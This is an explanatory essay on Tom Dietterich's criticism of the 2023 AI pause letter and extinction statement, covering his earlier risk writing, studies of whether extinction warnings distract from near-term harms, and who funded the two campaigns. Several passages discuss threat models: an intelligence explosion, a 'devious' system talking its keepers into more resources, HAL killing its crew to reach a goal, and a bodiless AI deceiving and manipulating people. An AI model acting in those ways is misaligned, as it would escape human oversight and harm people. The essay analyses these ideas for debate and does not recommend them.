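# Tom Dietterich's response to the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction statement

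## The two statements and what Dietterich had said before them

In the spring of 2023, two public statements warned that advanced AI might escape human control or cause human extinction. Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), discussed them in AIhub's July 2023 round-table, *AI risks, pause letters and the ensuing discourse*. He called the talk of existential threats "a distraction and a diversion" from more immediate ones. He suspected that some people promoting the warnings stood to gain money or market position from them, and he wanted his field to work on the security problems the new systems had already created.

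Dietterich disagreed with the two statements largely over whether existential risk or near-term harms should take priority. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Near-term harms are the damage that existing AI systems do or could soon do, such as fraud, bias, errors and cyberattacks.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

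The pause letter, the earlier of the two, came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, released earlier that month. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium".

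The pause letter makes its case for stopping with four rhetorical questions. Should people let machines fill their information channels with propaganda and falsehood? Should they automate away every job, "including the fulfilling ones"? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace them? Should they "risk loss of control of our civilization"? A critic worried about near-term harms could also have asked the first two, but the last two are about machines that did not exist in 2023. The letter never uses the word "extinction", and its first footnote cites a paper by Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, two prominent critics of large language models, alongside Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bender is the critic Dietterich named when he called the existential worry a distraction.

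The signatories wanted AI research to continue, but with a focus on making existing systems more accurate, robust, interpretable and trustworthy, among other qualities. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, open to outside audit and strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell real material from synthetic, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research. Dietterich had worked on robustness for years, so his hostility to the letter probably did not come from doubts about the value of such work.

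By 5 May 2023 the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, was first on its list of prominent names, followed by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Bart Selman, another past president of AAAI. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed.

The extinction statement followed on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit whose stated mission is to reduce societal-scale risks from AI, issued the one-sentence statement. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they placed it "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They did not propose a pause, a regulator or a research programme.

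The statement was deliberately short because Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, feared that a longer text would lose its core message and that "people might object to small details", as he explained in Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023). The center's stated aim in *Statement on AI Risk* was to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to let experts who took them seriously see how many others did too. In the press release, Hendrycks named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks that the world was already grappling with, and said that industry and governments "need to also" confront the threat to human existence.

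Such a short statement could attract people who would not sign a demand for a pause. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio headed the list of scientists. The heads of three leading labs also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of the three is among the prominent names on the pause letter. Meta's leaders did not sign. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, appears further down the list. He and Dietterich had co-written Dietterich's most careful account of AI risk eight years earlier.

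### A career in machine learning

Dietterich earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1984 and joined the faculty of Oregon State University the next year. Neumann (2019), in *An Interview with Thomas Dietterich*, described him as one of the pioneers of machine learning, with more than 200 refereed publications. He is best known for work on ensemble methods, which combine many imperfect predictors into a better one. A related technique, error-correcting output coding, splits a choice among many categories into yes-or-no questions, with enough redundancy that a few wrong answers do not change the result. He told Neumann that he was proudest of MAXQ, a method for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) that breaks a long task into a hierarchy of smaller ones. Much of his applied research concerned ecology and ecosystem management.

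He was founding president of the International Machine Learning Society from 2001 to 2008, executive editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, and a co-founder of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. He was president of AAAI from 2014 to 2016, when Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Musk began to warn the public about AI and reporters wanted an academic to answer them.

### What he expected to go wrong

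Dietterich held some of these views before reporters asked him about the two statements. He had served on AAAI's 2008–2009 panel on long-term AI futures. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), the charity evaluator's notes on his views, records that he considered crime the important short-term risk. He thought it was feasible to build malware that mutates over time or imitates a bank's customers on its website. He also described bots that spread misinformation through social networks to cause panic or move share prices.

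He did not rule out a runaway chain reaction of machines improving themselves, but he saw no evidence that one was likely. One reason he gave was limited memory. CALO, a learning assistant that the US military's research agency had funded in the 2000s, ran for about a week before it filled its disks, and hardly anyone was studying how a machine should forget. This argument about what machines could ever do depended heavily on the hardware of the time.

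A year later, he put it more plainly for the public. "The biggest risk is that those algorithms may not always work," he said in a 2015 news release from Oregon State University. He was thinking of self-driving cars, rescue robots and weapons, and he wanted systems that stay safe when their AI components make mistakes. He expected the most imminent malicious threat to be cyberattacks by people using AI. Machines that become self-aware and try to exterminate humans were, in the release's paraphrase, "more science fiction than scientific fact". On national radio that July, an interviewer asked him to imagine a day when AI runs the world. "We will not let AI run the world," he answered, as quoted in Oregon State University's *EECS's Tom Dietterich at the Forefront of AI Dialog* (2015).

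Even so, he did not oppose the people who were worried. In January 2015 he signed an open letter asking for more research on AI that is both capable and safe. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists him second among the prominent signatories, after Russell. The institute also published the pause letter eight years later. Musk responded to the 2015 letter within days by giving $10 million for a research programme that the institute would run. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important."

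Dietterich welcomed the gift. In the university's release, he said the risks of AI were getting "some long-overdue attention" and called the attention and the funding together "a very important step". He then won a grant from the programme. *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016) gives the recommended amount as $200,000. The project was about unknown unknowns, situations that a system's designers did not foresee and that its model of the world leaves out. When he criticised the institute in 2023, he had already signed its earlier letter and received support for his research from its programme.

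### The 2015 article with Horvitz

Dietterich and Horvitz, himself a former president of AAAI, first set out their view in a blog post that January, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. The fuller version came out in October in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. In it, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, named five classes of risk that needed attention as society came to rely on automated systems for high-stakes decisions:

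- Bugs in AI software can kill people, as bugs in ordinary software have. Machine learning adds a difficulty, because engineers struggle to guarantee how a learned system will behave in a situation they did not foresee. The authors suggested a second layer of software that watches the first and steps in or raises an alarm.
- Cyberattacks can take new forms against AI. By tampering with a system's training data, or with the preferences its designers encoded, an attacker could change what it does.
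- The "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem is a machine that takes an order literally. Told to reach the airport as quickly as possible, a self-driving car might do 125 miles per hour among pedestrians. A safe system has to work out what people intend, and stop to ask when it is unsure.
- Shared autonomy fails at the handover. A pilot who takes over from an autopilot without having followed events closely may misjudge the situation, and airline accidents have happened this way.
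- Socioeconomic effects include the loss of jobs and a growing gap between output per head and the median wage, which the authors thought automation partly explained.

Dietterich and Horvitz discussed superintelligence separately from the five risks. They judged that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems repeatedly design more intelligent successors, "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity puts on learning and reasoning. They added that self-design might still produce "significant jumps in competencies". They also noted that an autonomous system with access to financial markets, weapons or machines that synthesise biological molecules "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

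They concluded that computer scientists must keep investigating the loss of control of machine intelligence "via any pathway", even if those scientists judge the risk very small and far off. If the scientists' research showed a significant risk from superintelligence, they would then have to develop and adopt safety practices against it. "More importantly", the two wrote, the field should concentrate on the nearer problems.

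Some readers missed the first part. A poster on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about existential risk, presented the January version as "downplaying AI existential risks". The heading of that thread now reads *(misleading title removed)*. Both descriptions are partly justified, since the authors thought the danger small but asked for it to be studied.

### The intelligence explosion, in four steps

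Dietterich went further into the mechanism on his own. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, argued that nobody would set off such a chain reaction by accident, because it needs a system that repeats four steps:

1. It runs experiments on the world, since reasoning alone seldom yields new knowledge.
2. It finds simplifying structures. Most interesting reasoning problems are NP-hard, which means that on present understanding the cost of solving them grows exponentially with their size, and progress depends on finding some regularity that gets around this.
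3. It uses those discoveries to design new algorithms and computing devices.
4. It gives the new devices autonomy and resources, so that they can start again from the first step.

He considered the first three steps harmless in themselves and potentially very beneficial. He saw the danger in the fourth, which no system he knew of had taken. With enough repetition, he wrote, "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion". He did not count on complexity to prevent one, since few computer scientists would say they had already found all the shortcuts. He used the complexity argument more cautiously here than in the article with Horvitz.

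His remedy was to limit the resources that an automated designer can pass on to what it designs. Some people had objected that a "devious" system could talk its keepers into giving it more. Dietterich thought that made good science fiction, but that the limits are easy to set in practice because engineers set them every day when they test new devices. That may be true for engineers who want to set limits, but the pause letter assumed that labs "locked in an out-of-control race" would not hold back unless something made them. Dietterich and the letter largely agreed on the principle itself. He wrote that "we must not grant autonomy to systems that we do not understand" or to ones that we cannot control.

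He took the same position in 2019, when Neumann asked him for a favourite film about AI and he chose *2001: A Space Odyssey* for its accuracy. He said that the ship's computer, HAL, does not "go rogue" but "creatively achieves the objective programmed by its creators", killing the crew as a side effect. The film repeats the theme of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, and he and Horvitz had written that many scenarios of out-of-control superintelligence are variations on it. He therefore accepted that a machine could kill people while carrying out a badly specified goal, but he doubted that this would happen soon or on a scale that threatened the human species.

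Dietterich had said all of that in print, including the order of priorities, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. His tone became harsher in 2023. In 2015 he had treated public alarm about AI as an overdue source of attention and money for safety research, but now he thought it was drawing attention away.

*What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reports that nobody adopted the six-month pause. The Future of Life Institute went on to make larger demands. Its 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence drew 134,015 signatures, and it then attacked attempts to build AI that can build itself in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The extinction statement was still on its issuer's website in November 2026, under the title *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. Two months earlier, leading figures in the field had endorsed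 a new warning of the same kind, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

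## The argument that extinction warnings distract from nearer dangers

Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol led the AIhub discussion and opened it by asking how the panel felt about the talk of existential threats. Dietterich answered first. He sided with Emily Bender "and a lot of the critics" in calling such talk a distraction, and added that existential threats were very hard to assess. He said climate change and synthetic biology were also potential existential threats, "and which ones are more likely? I don't know." He said he knew from working with ecologists that "every species goes extinct with probability one".

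The rest of his answer was about deception. He said that once machines could pass the Turing test, meaning that people could not tell their conversation from a human's, the field should have expected deepfakes (synthetic images, video or audio that pass for real people) and a range of new security problems. He was "just stunned" that he had not thought of this earlier. He was being a little hard on himself, since he had warned of AI-assisted cybercrime in 2014 and 2015.

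Dietterich thought that engineers could keep hardening APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. He worried more about social engineering attacks, which deceive people instead of breaking into machines and which he said "seem to be the hardest to defend against". Criminals had told a woman he knew that they were holding her daughter, and had immediately let her speak to what Dietterich called "a synthetic daughter". It took the woman about an hour to discover the deception.

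When Dietterich said in this answer, "I don't think they're existential," he was referring to the new threats that the technology makes possible, namely deepfakes and cyberattacks. He did not say that AI could never cause human extinction, and he gave no probability for it. In 2015 he had refused to rule out an intelligence explosion, and he did not retract that in his remarks to the panel.

Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had other nearer dangers in mind. When the pause letter came out, she wrote on Twitter that "the risks and harms have never been about 'too powerful AI'", as VentureBeat's *Open letter calling for AI pause shines light on fierce debate* reported. She listed the concentration of power in human hands, the reproduction of systems of oppression, and damage to the information and natural ecosystems. Fake voices are a form of damage to the information ecosystem,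 but most of her list is about power and injustice, while Dietterich was talking about crime. He agreed with her that extinction was the wrong subject, without necessarily sharing her view of which dangers to discuss instead.

Many critics made the distraction argument that year, the claim that attention to extinction from AI takes attention away from nearer harms. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a reply to the pause letter, the complaint is that such worries "have sucked up the oxygen". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, later turned the argument into formal premises. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.) In their version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies to steer discussion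 towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for machines that do not exist yet. They attributed this reconstruction to no particular critic, and Dietterich's first answer contains none of the four effects. His reasoning was simpler:

1. Attention is limited, so worry about extinction uses up attention that nearer dangers need.
2. Nobody can say how likely the various existential threats are, so nobody can rank them.
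3. The nearer dangers have already arrived and need a response from the field.

He stated the second and third more or less outright. The first is implicit in the word "distraction".

### Does one worry crowd out another?

The first premise is a claim about cause and effect, and critics in 2023 mostly asserted it without evidence. The mathematician Häggström, who places himself mainly on the safety side, pointed out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that the effect could go either way. Suppose people have 100 units of attention for the dangers of AI, 20 for extinction and 80 for nearer harms. If attention to extinction grows to 50 and the total stays fixed, attention to nearer harms drops to 50. But alarm about extinction may also make people take the whole subject more seriously. If the total grows to 150, with 50 still going to extinction, attention to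 nearer harms rises to 100.

Häggström knew of two early attempts to find out which of these had happened. Grunewald (2023) looked at indirect measures of attention and funding for work on present-day harms, including Google searches and the funding of AI ethics organisations. Most of these measures rose over the rest of 2023, after the two statements. This is weak evidence about the warnings' effect, because ChatGPT had increased interest in everything to do with AI, and the measures might have risen even more without the warnings. Friedrich (2023) ran an experiment and found that people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to tackling problems of AI ethics.

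Hoes and Gilardi (2025) then tested the claim on a much larger scale in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants in the treatment groups each saw five news headlines with their opening text. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

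Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines affected these ratings. The values in the last column are adjusted for the number of tests the researchers ran, and by convention a value under 0.05 counts as a real effect.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
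|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
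| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, that of impact in the second study, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not reappear in the third study, which was larger and which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check the earlier results. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely.

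This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary people stop caring about bias or fraud. It is weaker evidence about limited attention, because participants could rate every danger highly, while a government with one bill to pass or a foundation with one grant to award has to choose. Hoes was careful to say in the University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar view. The experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and the agendas of institutions. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, whom the overview cites, argue that influential governance agendas can cause documented harms to be overlooked.

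The evidence about lawmakers consists only of examples. Swoboda and colleagues noted that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one bill aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues conceded that some trade-offs exist. For instance, someone worried about today's systems might want developers to remove bias and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that ineffective.

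Extinction warnings may also hold too little of the public's attention to distract from nearer dangers. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that campaigns built on existential risk had failed to produce sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents.

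This evidence does not directly test Dietterich's version of the argument, though. He wanted researchers to "think really hard as a community" about the new threats, so he feared that computer scientists would be distracted. Hoes and Gilardi surveyed the public, and Google searches do not measure what machine learning laboratories work on. A fair test of his version would track research topics, conference sessions and grants in his own field before and after the spring of 2023. Until someone runs one, the evidence counts mainly against the distraction argument that other critics made about the public.

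### Ranking threats that nobody can measure

Dietterich's remark about species is true, but it gives almost no guidance on what to do. If the risk of extinction is *p* every year, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This approaches zero over time however small *p* is, so extinction is eventually certain. But the chance of extinction within a period that anyone can plan for depends on *p*. Over a century, it is about 0.01% at a constant yearly risk of one in a million and about 9.5% at one in a thousand. A species would last a million years on average at the first rate and a thousand at the second.

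*AI might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the chance of doom at a few percent and mentioned a philosopher who had once put it at about 30%. A commenter noted that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies an extinction risk of roughly one in a million a year, and guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years was about one in ten million. These figures do not all cover the same period. Even so, estimates from careful people that differ by a factor of a million or so are not measurements, and to that extent Dietterich was right.

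Forecasters can estimate a probability from past cases or derive it from a theory. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they can do neither for extinction by AI, because nothing similar enough has happened before and nobody has the necessary theory. This explains the spread in their estimates. It is also a fair objection to the extinction statement, whose signatories in effect ranked AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but offered no estimate to support that ranking.

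The same objection applies to anyone who treats the risk as small. Häggström called it "epistemically reckless" to use the uncertainties as an excuse to assume that superhuman AI is impossible or at least decades away. In October 2026 the mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, made much the same admission as Dietterich but drew the opposite conclusion. Gowers had until recently worried more about climate change. He then joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, partly because "I don't really know how much I ought to be worried". With stakes so high, he wanted as many people as possible to think about the question.

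Gowers calculated that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. The 0.1% is as much a guess as any other figure in this debate, and nobody knows whether an institute would lower the risk by that much, by a thousandth of that, or at all. Anyone could also do the same calculation for engineered pandemics, so it doesn't show which threat is likelier, which was Dietterich's question. But it does make it hard to justify ignoring the risk just because it is uncertain, since even a small chance of a small reduction would be worth considerable effort.

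Neither Häggström nor Gowers was replying to Dietterich. If Dietterich cannot say how likely extinction from AI is, he cannot argue that it deserves less attention than fraud because it is less likely. He and Horvitz handled this problem better in 2015 than he did in 2023, by asking computer scientists to keep investigating the loss of control even if they thought the risk very small.

### Nearer dangers and larger ones

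Dietterich only hinted at a better case for putting fraud first. The attacks are already happening, so researchers can study them, build a defence and find out within months whether it works, while someone trying to prevent extinction may never learn whether the effort made any difference. On this view, nearer dangers come first because work on them is more likely to succeed, and people can accept that without knowing the odds of extinction.

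People who prioritize extinction risk usually point to the size of the loss. Geoffrey Hinton, as Häggström quotes him, considered the replacement of humans by much cleverer machines "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", but agreed that those "need to be confronted urgently". People who prioritize extinction risk also dispute that the danger is far off. Häggström noted that in 2020 the median date for transformative AI in the most respected forecast was three decades away, and that by 2024 many estimates had fallen to less than ten years. He proposed that people stop calling the risk "long-term".

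In October 2026, Gowers wrote that a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years was "in some circles" not an extreme position. Spread evenly, that is a risk of about 7% a year, some 70,000 times the mammal extinction rate. Gowers did not adopt the figure himself, and those circles may be badly wrong. But anyone who believes it would count extinction among the near dangers. Dietterich's ordering depends on extinction being remote. He had argued in 2015 that it was, but he gave the panel no new argument for this.

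The two kinds of danger also overlap in practice, as Dietterich's example of a synthetic daughter illustrates. A common objection to extinction scenarios is that a program without a body cannot do much. Häggström replied that it could use people, and that it would need skill in deception and social manipulation to do so. A hostile machine would therefore have to get past human judgement, which is what Dietterich most wanted to protect from convincing fakes. Better defences against such fakes would be of some use in both cases.

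Near-term harms may also add to existential risk in slower ways. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing systems can magnify other threats to humanity, even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. This gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about Dietterich's list, though the same work may not address both kinds of risk. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the pause letter but criticised the signatories for mixing propaganda and lost jobs with the loss of human control, since the two sets of problems "require very different approaches". He also doubted that including the nearer harms would win over many of the people who cared about them, and cited Bender's reaction as an example.

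Hauert pressed the AIhub panel on whether any of them was really worried about extinction, given how many leading researchers had signed. Nobody said yes, though Sanmay Das of George Mason University came closest. He was "very strongly in the camp" that did not put AI on the same scale as nuclear war, biotechnology or climate change, but when people he greatly respected said otherwise, "it does make me question myself". He added that even seven or eight years earlier he could not have anticipated how fast language technology would move.

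Das was treating the signatures as evidence, which is reasonable when nobody has measured the risk, although Hinton and Bengio could both be wrong and other eminent researchers disagree with them. Dietterich had just described a similar failure of foresight about deepfakes, which he took as a reason to look harder at the nearest threats. Das's own failure made him less sure of his doubts about extinction, though he still suspected that money and incentives were distorting the public debate.

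## The argument about who gained from the statements

Dietterich came back to the question of money later in the same discussion. Both statements, he said in AIhub, came from organisations that live mainly on "donors who are worried about existential threats". He found the texts "exactly like fundraising letters that I get from politicians". He then sorted the people behind them into three groups:

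- The Future of Life Institute, for which the exercise was "very much in their interest in raising money".
- People from "companies like OpenAI", who might secure their lead by focusing on distant threats and so helping to bring in rules that "raise barriers to entry for other companies".
- Scientists such as Hinton and Bengio, whom he thought "genuinely concerned".

Dietterich voiced only a suspicion about the scientists, saying he felt they "might be being exploited by these other groups". He was also careful about the companies. He said he did not know the people, "so it's hard to know their motives", and he credited the point about barriers to "many critics". He himself said only that the companies "have an incentive to be doing that". He did not hedge his claim about the institute and its fundraising, which is also the easiest one to check.

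### Who paid for the two organisations

Dietterich was right about the kind of donor but probably wrong about the fundraising. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025), the institute spent $16.3 million that year and took in about $625,000. It covered the difference from an endowment funded largely by a 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, values that gift at $665.8 million in cryptocurrency and reports that one individual gave $600,000 of the 2023 income. Everyone else therefore gave a total of about $25,000, in a year when more than 33,000 people signed the pause letter.

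The institute describes its own fundraising in 2023 as "limited", and its accounts support this. But it counted more than 1,300 articles mentioning it in six months, so it may have gained influence, which an organisation with a large endowment may want more than money. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the pause letter cited, objected on those grounds. She told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter promoted priorities and "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI".

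Buterin turned out to be a poor example of a donor the campaign was meant to please. The Future of Life Institute says on its *Finances* page that he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. In March 2026 he said he was no longer closely aligned with it, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*. He had expected the institute to cash in $10–25 million of his tokens at most, but it got about $500 million. He also disliked its move from a broad agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy about AI.

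Many people in 2023 assumed that the institute's money came from Elon Musk. Reuters first called the Musk Foundation its primary donor, then corrected this to "a major donor". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter and called the suggestion that Musk was trying to slow down the competition "quite hilarious". Musk had paid for the institute's first grant programme, which supported Dietterich's research. The institute now refuses money from any AI company, including Musk's.

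The Center for AI Safety also got most of its money from one donor, but through a series of new grants. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that lists risks from advanced AI among its focus areas, recommended the grants, and the foundation Good Ventures paid them. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* lists a grant of $5.16 million in November 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* lists another $4.03 million in April 2023, the month before the extinction statement. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which draws on tax filings, reports $13.0 million in grants to the center from all sources for 2023 and 2024, including $9.2 million from Good Ventures. The Future of Life Institute gave the center $22,000.

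The center relied on new grants while the institute drew on its endowment, so Dietterich's comparison with fundraising letters fits the center better. Open Philanthropy, the center's main donor, was evidently pleased with the publicity, since it later listed the headlines the center had made among the results of its own early commitment to AI safety. Even so, in October 2023, less than five months after the statement, Open Philanthropy recommended a final $1.87 million as an "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations.

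### What a motive can show

Suppose all of Dietterich's suspicions were correct. In Bayes' theorem, hearing a warning multiplies the odds that a danger is real by this ratio:

P(warning | danger is real) ÷ P(warning | danger is not real)

If an organisation would issue the same warning whether or not the danger is real, because it needs donations or wants regulation, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the warning doesn't change the odds of danger. A warning would be evidence of safety only if the speaker were more likely to give it when there is nothing to fear, and nobody has suggested that. Dietterich also exempted Hinton and Bengio from suspicion and gave the panel no reason to think they were mistaken, so their testimony keeps whatever weight it had before.

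We also can't infer much from the donors' worry. People who fear extinction set up organisations to prevent it, and others who share the fear pay for them, much as people who worry about cancer pay for cancer research. From the outside, these organisations look the same as ones that stoke fear to raise money. Dietterich did not object to money from worried donors in 2015, when he welcomed Musk's gift to the same institute.

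Nine days after the date on the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute replied to critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It answered the charge of hype by saying that it knew of no natural barrier to machines that match people at almost any task, but added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." It denied neglecting present harms, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for a US framework on managing AI risk. It also said that a pause would affect only "a very small pool of actors", the labs able to train something larger than GPT-4. An organisation defending itself would naturally say such things, but the last point follows from the text of the pause letter. It counts against the view that the letter was meant to protect the leading companies, because the pause would have stopped them and left smaller rivals free to catch up.

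### Whether the scientists were exploited

In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed. They wrote to the first hundred with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory from MIT, 143 people in all. Thirty-seven replied. The students interviewed 21 of them, and others filled in a form. The study was a course paper, and the students acknowledged its "unabashed sampling bias". The sample was small and self-selected, so percentages drawn from it would not be reliable.

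Almost none of the 37 signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, though some wanted one. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit". Several others thought six months was unrealistic or the wrong step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he saw the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand said, "Obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this." Other signatories hoped to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, to hurry regulators along, or to get the public's attention.

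A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe, and many shared Dietterich's worries. Vardi feared better phishing emails. Rosman expected fake kidnappings with cloned voices to become far more effective, and Dietterich described the same crime to the AIhub panel.

This evidence can support either reading of the word "exploited". The respondents knew what they were signing and had their own purposes, so nobody tricked them. But the institute used the credibility of people who did not share its central fear, and readers who saw a long list of experts could easily have assumed that they did. In its replies to critics, the institute conceded that not all signatories agreed "a hundred percent" and added "that's OK".

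Bengio is an unlikely victim, since the institute consulted him and Stuart Russell while its staff were writing the letter. He gave his reasons for signing in a blog post, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He wrote that machines could now pass for people in conversation, and he feared that someone would use this to manipulate voters and that power would gather in the hands of a few people, companies or countries. He called it "technically wrong" to suppose that GPT-4 itself would become autonomous. He distanced himself from "long-termism", the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, and wrote that harm to people alive today is "much more tangible". He had little hope that the companies would slow down.

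That is closer to Dietterich's position than to the one he was attacking. Bengio had also noticed the companies' interest, and suspected that many people inside them wanted "regulation that levels the playing field" because less cautious firms had been able to get ahead by cutting corners since ChatGPT came out. Dietterich's critics saw the same wish for rules as a way to keep others out.

### Did the companies want barriers to entry?

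Regulatory capture occurs when established companies shape rules to their own advantage. In the version Dietterich passed on, leading companies welcome expensive rules because newcomers cannot afford them. Shortly before, Sanmay Das had suggested nearly the opposite to the panel, saying that talk of extinction might help some people to "keep regulation away". The two suspicions predict different lobbying, so the companies' later conduct can help decide between them.

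Neither statement settles who gained. Altman criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but he signed the extinction statement, which proposed no rules. Hendrycks, who had kept the extinction statement to one sentence to avoid quarrels over details, told Fortune he hoped it would inspire "additional thought on policies that could actually reduce these risks". Fortune columnist David Meyer suspected that company heads liked the statement because it made their technology sound powerful "while avoiding any concrete actions that could limit the A.I. leaders' future options". Both accounts can be true, because leaving out details avoids commitments as well as quarrels.

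By 2025 the accusation of regulatory capture was aimed mainly at Anthropic. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that in June the company's head, Dario Amodei, opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws and asked Congress for transparency rules instead. In October David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups, according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so anyone who discounts a warning because of its author's interests should also discount his accusation.

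Anthropic has since given $40 million to Public First Action, a political committee on the side of regulation, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). The former diplomat James Andrew Lewis said of such efforts, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." But Leading the Future, a committee with links to OpenAI, was spending against a candidate whom Anthropic's side supported. The heads of both companies had signed the extinction statement. A shared wish for barriers to entry is a poor explanation of why both signed, given this later conflict over regulation.

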